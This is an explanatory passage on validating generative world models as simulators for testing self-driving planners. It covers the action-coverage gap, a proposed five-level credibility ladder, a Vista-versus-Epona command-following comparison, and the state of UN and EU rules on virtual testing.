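In the training recordings, a human driver chose the action. For any given scene, the model has therefore seen only the actions that drivers tend to take there, and a planner under test may choose others. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. Let $\beta(a \mid o)$ be the probability that the recorded drivers take action $a$ in scene $o$, and $\pi(a \mid o)$ the probability that the planner does. The training data can support the model's predictions only if

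$$\beta(a \mid o) > 0 \quad\text{whenever}\quad \pi(a \mid o) > 0,$$

and in practice the model needs many examples of the action, not just one.

Suppose a world model is trained on recordings of careful drivers, which include thousands of lane changes but hardly any emergency swerves. When a planner swerves hard to avoid an oncoming car, the model has to extrapolate and may get the motion wrong. It may show the car moving smoothly aside when real tyres would have lost their grip, so the planner passes a test that it would fail on the road. Or it may turn the swerve into a gentle lane change like those in its training data, so the planner hits a car in the simulation that it would have missed on the road.

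Tests of rare situations make the problem worse because they call for unusual actions. NeuroNCAP's frontal scenario, for example, demands a sharp swerve.

Common actions can mislead a world model too. People usually merge when another driver has left them room. A model trained on recordings of these merges may learn that room appears whenever a car merges. In its simulations, other cars would then make way for a planner that forced its way into traffic. This is causal confusion, as with the brake light on the dashboard, and more recordings of such merges would not correct it.

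The size of the gap depends partly on how the simulator uses the world model. OmniDreams only generates the view from a position that other software has calculated, so an unusual swerve can produce bad images but can't make the simulator misplace the car. A world model that receives only a commanded path, with no map, also has to get the motion right.

### The five levels

Oefinger and colleagues adapt two principles from existing practice. One comes from verification, validation and accreditation, an engineering procedure for approving simulators. It determines whether a simulator is accurate enough for a stated purpose, not how realistic it is overall. If the purpose is to test a planner, the world model has to respond accurately to the actions that planner chooses.

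The other principle, from automotive safety standards, is that developers must declare the conditions under which their claims hold. Engineers choose those conditions for a conventional system, but for a world model they depend on its training data, so the team calls them the training envelope.

The result is a ladder of five levels. A world model can't reach one level without meeting the requirements of those below.

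| Level | What developers must show | Evidence | What a verdict is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks real and stays stable | Scores such as FVD | Nothing |
| L1: action-robust | Different commands produce correspondingly different video | Comparison of commanded and generated manoeuvres | Nothing |
| L2: envelope-declared | Reactions are valid under stated conditions and for a stated time | Checks against real motion; a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs | Valid inside the envelope only |
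| L3: failure-attributable | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the planner's | Known signs of simulator failure; a procedure for separating the two causes | As L2, but failures outside the envelope have a known source |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality | Measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes | Safety evidence inside the envelope |

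The detector at L2 is essential, because a world model will produce a confident-looking video for any input. Oefinger and colleagues suggest conformal prediction as one way to build it. The developer first needs a score for how unfamiliar an input is, such as its distance from the nearest training image. The developer then scores $n$ familiar examples that were not used in training, and refuses any later input that scores above the $k$-th smallest, where

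$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 199 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 190, and the detector will refuse at most 5% of familiar inputs on average.

That guarantee covers only mistaken refusals. If the score is bad at recognising floods, the detector may accept every flooded street, and the 5% figure will still be correct. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble a random draw from the same source as the examples, but in a closed-loop test the planner's actions influence later inputs. Another suggestion is to train several copies of the world model and refuse an input if their predictions diverge, but copies trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong prediction.

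For L3, the team proposes calibrating against records of real failures, such as moments when a safety driver had to take over. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that real failure data are scarce. Lambertenghi and colleagues separated the causes in their model car by giving its planner the exact positions of obstacles, but a world model often doesn't have exact positions.

L4 requires a correlation, but the proposal sets no minimum for it. Nvidia's ranking of four planners in OmniDreams is roughly the kind of evidence L4 requires, except that Nvidia compared it with results from another simulator instead of results from the road. The closest example the team cites is WorldGym, where the ranking of robot-control programs in a world model could match their ranking on real robots.

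A correlation also does not measure what share of real failures the world model misses. To show with 95% confidence that the world model misses fewer than 10% of them, testers need at least 29 independent real failures, and it must reproduce every one, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. Waymo's 24 reported entries into construction zones and closed lanes would be too few, even if they were independent.

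### Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two openly available world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Vista generates a whole clip at once and Epona one frame at a time. Both accept a commanded path for the car.

The test used 400 clips from nuScenes, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres such as curving left or stopping. Each model generated a video from a commanded path, and a separate network, the ACT-Estimator, then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the video. On real video, its path estimates were off by 0.77 metres on average. When the team used its method to score Vista videos that other researchers had already evaluated, the result matched their published score.

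| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | **151.3** | 159.4 |
| FVD with features more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | **51.6** | 86.1 |
| Distance between generated and real sets of paths (lower is better) | 2.72 | **2.59** |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | **54%** |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | **2.35 m** |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | **28%** |
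| Time for which the average error stays within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | **3.2 s** |

Vista's videos look better, but Epona follows commands better. Vista's lead in ordinary FVD is only about 5%, which would be weak evidence by itself, but it leads clearly in the motion-sensitive version. A car's motion can evidently look natural even when the car doesn't go where the planner sent it.

Neither model follows commands reliably. Epona made the wrong manoeuvre in almost half of the videos and Vista in two-thirds, although some of these errors are the estimator's mistakes. Epona was nearly perfect at curves and constant speed, but both models were poor at starting and stopping, and failing to stop on command is a serious fault in a model used for safety tests.

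Both models still pass L1, because Oefinger and colleagues require only that a model match the command significantly more often than chance. Choosing randomly among eight manoeuvres would give about 50 matches in 400 videos, and 64 would already be significantly better. A world model could therefore pass L1 even if 84% of its videos showed the wrong manoeuvre.

The time limits in the last row are also generous. The team chose 1.8 metres because it is half the width of an American lane, but a car 1.9 metres wide crosses the line after drifting 0.85 metres sideways. Some of the error is along the road, though, which does not take the car out of its lane. The error is also averaged over the whole period. If it grows steadily from zero, it is twice the average by the end, or about 3.4 metres for Epona after 3.2 seconds. A NeuroNCAP collision takes about four seconds to develop, so even Epona's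 limit would run out before the impact.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The team generated Epona's videos with its own conversion software, but took Vista's from an existing collection. The two models also differ in design, size and training data, so it's unclear from the results why one follows commands better. Two models are enough to show that visual quality and command-following can diverge, but too few to estimate how often they do.

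Above L1, the team measured only the time limit, and it compared the generated path with the command rather than with how a real car moves. It did not test whether Vista or Epona could detect and refuse unfamiliar inputs, and it did not run a planner in either model. By the proposal's own standard, a verdict from either model has no value yet as safety evidence.

### The trouble with rare scenes

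The proposal rejects any test result from a scene outside the range of the world model's training data. Taken literally, this rule would exclude scenes that are missing from the recordings, which are the main reason testers want a world model.

One reply is that the planner and the world model have different training data, so a scene can be OOD for a planner trained in a few sunny cities but not for a world model trained on video from around the world. Waymo makes this argument for building on Genie 3, and it is a good one for snow, which many people have filmed from moving cars.

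A generated scene is weaker evidence for events that people have mostly filmed from outside a car. A world model's training data may include news footage of floods and recordings of cars braking on dry roads, but none of a car braking in deep water. The model would then generate a convincing flood, but the car's response would be a guess. The envelope therefore has to cover combinations of scenes and actions, but ordinary video seldom includes a record of the driver's steering and braking.

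Developers could fill some of the gap by having a professional driver perform hundreds of emergency swerves on a closed track and adding the recordings to the world model's training data. This would help with unusual manoeuvres around familiar objects, but developers can't stage every unusual object.

Refusing unfamiliar inputs also creates a problem in closed-loop tests, because a run may start inside the envelope and leave it when the planner does something unusual. Suppose that in 100 runs a planner brakes in time 60 times, crashes 10 times without reacting, and swerves hard 30 times. If the detector cancels every run with a hard swerve, the planner passes 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%. Its true pass rate could be from 60% to 90%, depending on how the swerves would have ended. Testers should therefore report the cancelled runs along with the pass rate.

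Another reply is to treat a failure in a generated scene as a lead and confirm it on a test track. Suppose that a planner would really fail in 50 of 1,000 scenes. The world model reproduces 70% of these failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of the other scenes:

| | Would really fail | Would really pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in the generated scene | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Passes in the generated scene | 15 | 760 | 775 |

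Engineers who stage the 225 failures on a track find one real fault for every six or seven tests, compared with one for every 20 if they picked scenes at random. So even an unreliable world model can save them a lot of work, and once the real car has failed on the track, the result is valid no matter how they found the scene. But the method is useless if all the simulated failures are false alarms, as they were in the Donkey Car experiment.

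Some leads are also impossible to follow up directly, because engineers can't stage events such as tornadoes. At best, they can check whether the planner has the same trouble with an obstacle they can stage.

Statistically, a pass can count for more than a failure, depending on the world model's error rates. In the example, a failure in the generated scene raises the chance of a real fault from 5% to 16%, and a pass lowers it to 1.9%. If the world model instead reproduced 90% of real failures and raised false alarms in 40% of the other scenes, a pass would be the stronger evidence, because it would divide the odds of a real fault by six, while a failure would multiply them by only 2.25.

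Engineers can check a failure by staging one scene, but to check the passes they would have to stage all 775, which is the work the simulation was meant to save. Nobody knows the world model's error rates outside the envelope either, so engineers can't calculate how much evidence a pass provides. The proposal's rule is therefore reasonable for safety claims, and it still lets developers use a world model to search for faults in stranger scenes.

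### What official rules require of virtual tests

Two voluntary international standards from 2022 are relevant. ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns dangers that arise even when nothing has broken, as when Waymo's car detected deep water and drove on. ISO 34502 gives a framework for evaluating automated driving systems with test scenarios. According to Oefinger and colleagues, the methods in both rely on a conventional simulator that engineers can check against independent measurements, and nobody has adapted them to generative world models.

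Binding rules come mainly from national governments, the European Union and the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations. In June 2026 the forum adopted rules for automated driving, which, as UN News (2026) reports, require manufacturers to show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. The rules exist in two versions, because countries belong to two different agreements:

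| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals | Not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26, for parties to a separate agreement | Established, but binding only where a country writes it into its own law |
| UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance | In force since September 2024 |
| EU approval rules for automated driving | In force |

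Regulation 185 is still formally a draft. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Each country is expected to start incorporating the GTR into national law, in whole or in part, but may notify the forum that it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China has said that its national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

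Under the GTR, manufacturers must combine simulation with tests on tracks and real roads and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the car can drive safely. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft puts significant weight on the credibility of testing and relies on a general process of safety assurance rather than explicit performance figures.

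*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London, gives the most detailed account of the simulation requirements. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and so benefits from strict requirements. He says the draft requires manufacturers to state what their simulation tools are suitable for, document the assumptions and sources of uncertainty, give numerical estimates of the errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum level of realism, but the quality of the simulation has to match the risk involved.

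Some of this resembles the proposal's L2. A European Commission paper of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors run their confirmatory tests virtually, though the tests should stay "within the scope and capability of the toolchain being used". A training envelope similarly defines the scope of a world model. L2 goes further by requiring the model to detect and refuse anything outside that envelope.

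The older rules take a similar approach. The text of Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes an annex of principles for judging the credibility of virtual tools. The EU's approval rules for automated driving also set criteria for assessing a manufacturer's virtual test results.

These requirements are general enough to cover a world model but appear to contain nothing specific to learned simulators. Explaining differences between the simulation and reality would probably be the hardest requirement to meet. If a car brakes too well in a conventional simulator, an engineer can find the wrong friction value and correct it, whereas in a world model the cause may be spread across the whole network. The developer could still measure how large the error usually is, and regulators would have to decide whether that is enough.

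Companies are moving ahead before it is settled when generated scenes count as safety evidence. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reported that in December 2025 the British developer Wayve began offering its GAIA-3 world model for validating driving systems. In *AI-driven high-fidelity autonomous driving simulation and quantitative credibility evaluation*, a November conference talk from the simulation company 51Sim, Bao and Mao (2026) presented a method for assessing reconstructed and generated scenes, and described the method as aligned with Regulation 171.

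Regulators have begun to discuss AI mainly as part of the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan proposed in October 2026 to review the UN rules for end-to-end driving systems because these systems' decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce and trace after an accident. All three concerns apply equally to a world model used to evaluate such a system, but the summary of Japan's paper doesn't mention simulators.

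The UN group plans to amend both new rules, with drafts due by January 2028 and final proposals by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission has already submitted a paper on the credibility and testing provisions. A UN workshop has discussed letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the workshop did not settle how to define levels of credibility or how large a safety margin to require for uncertain results. The forum expects a reference document on AI in June 2027. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on advanced testing methods.
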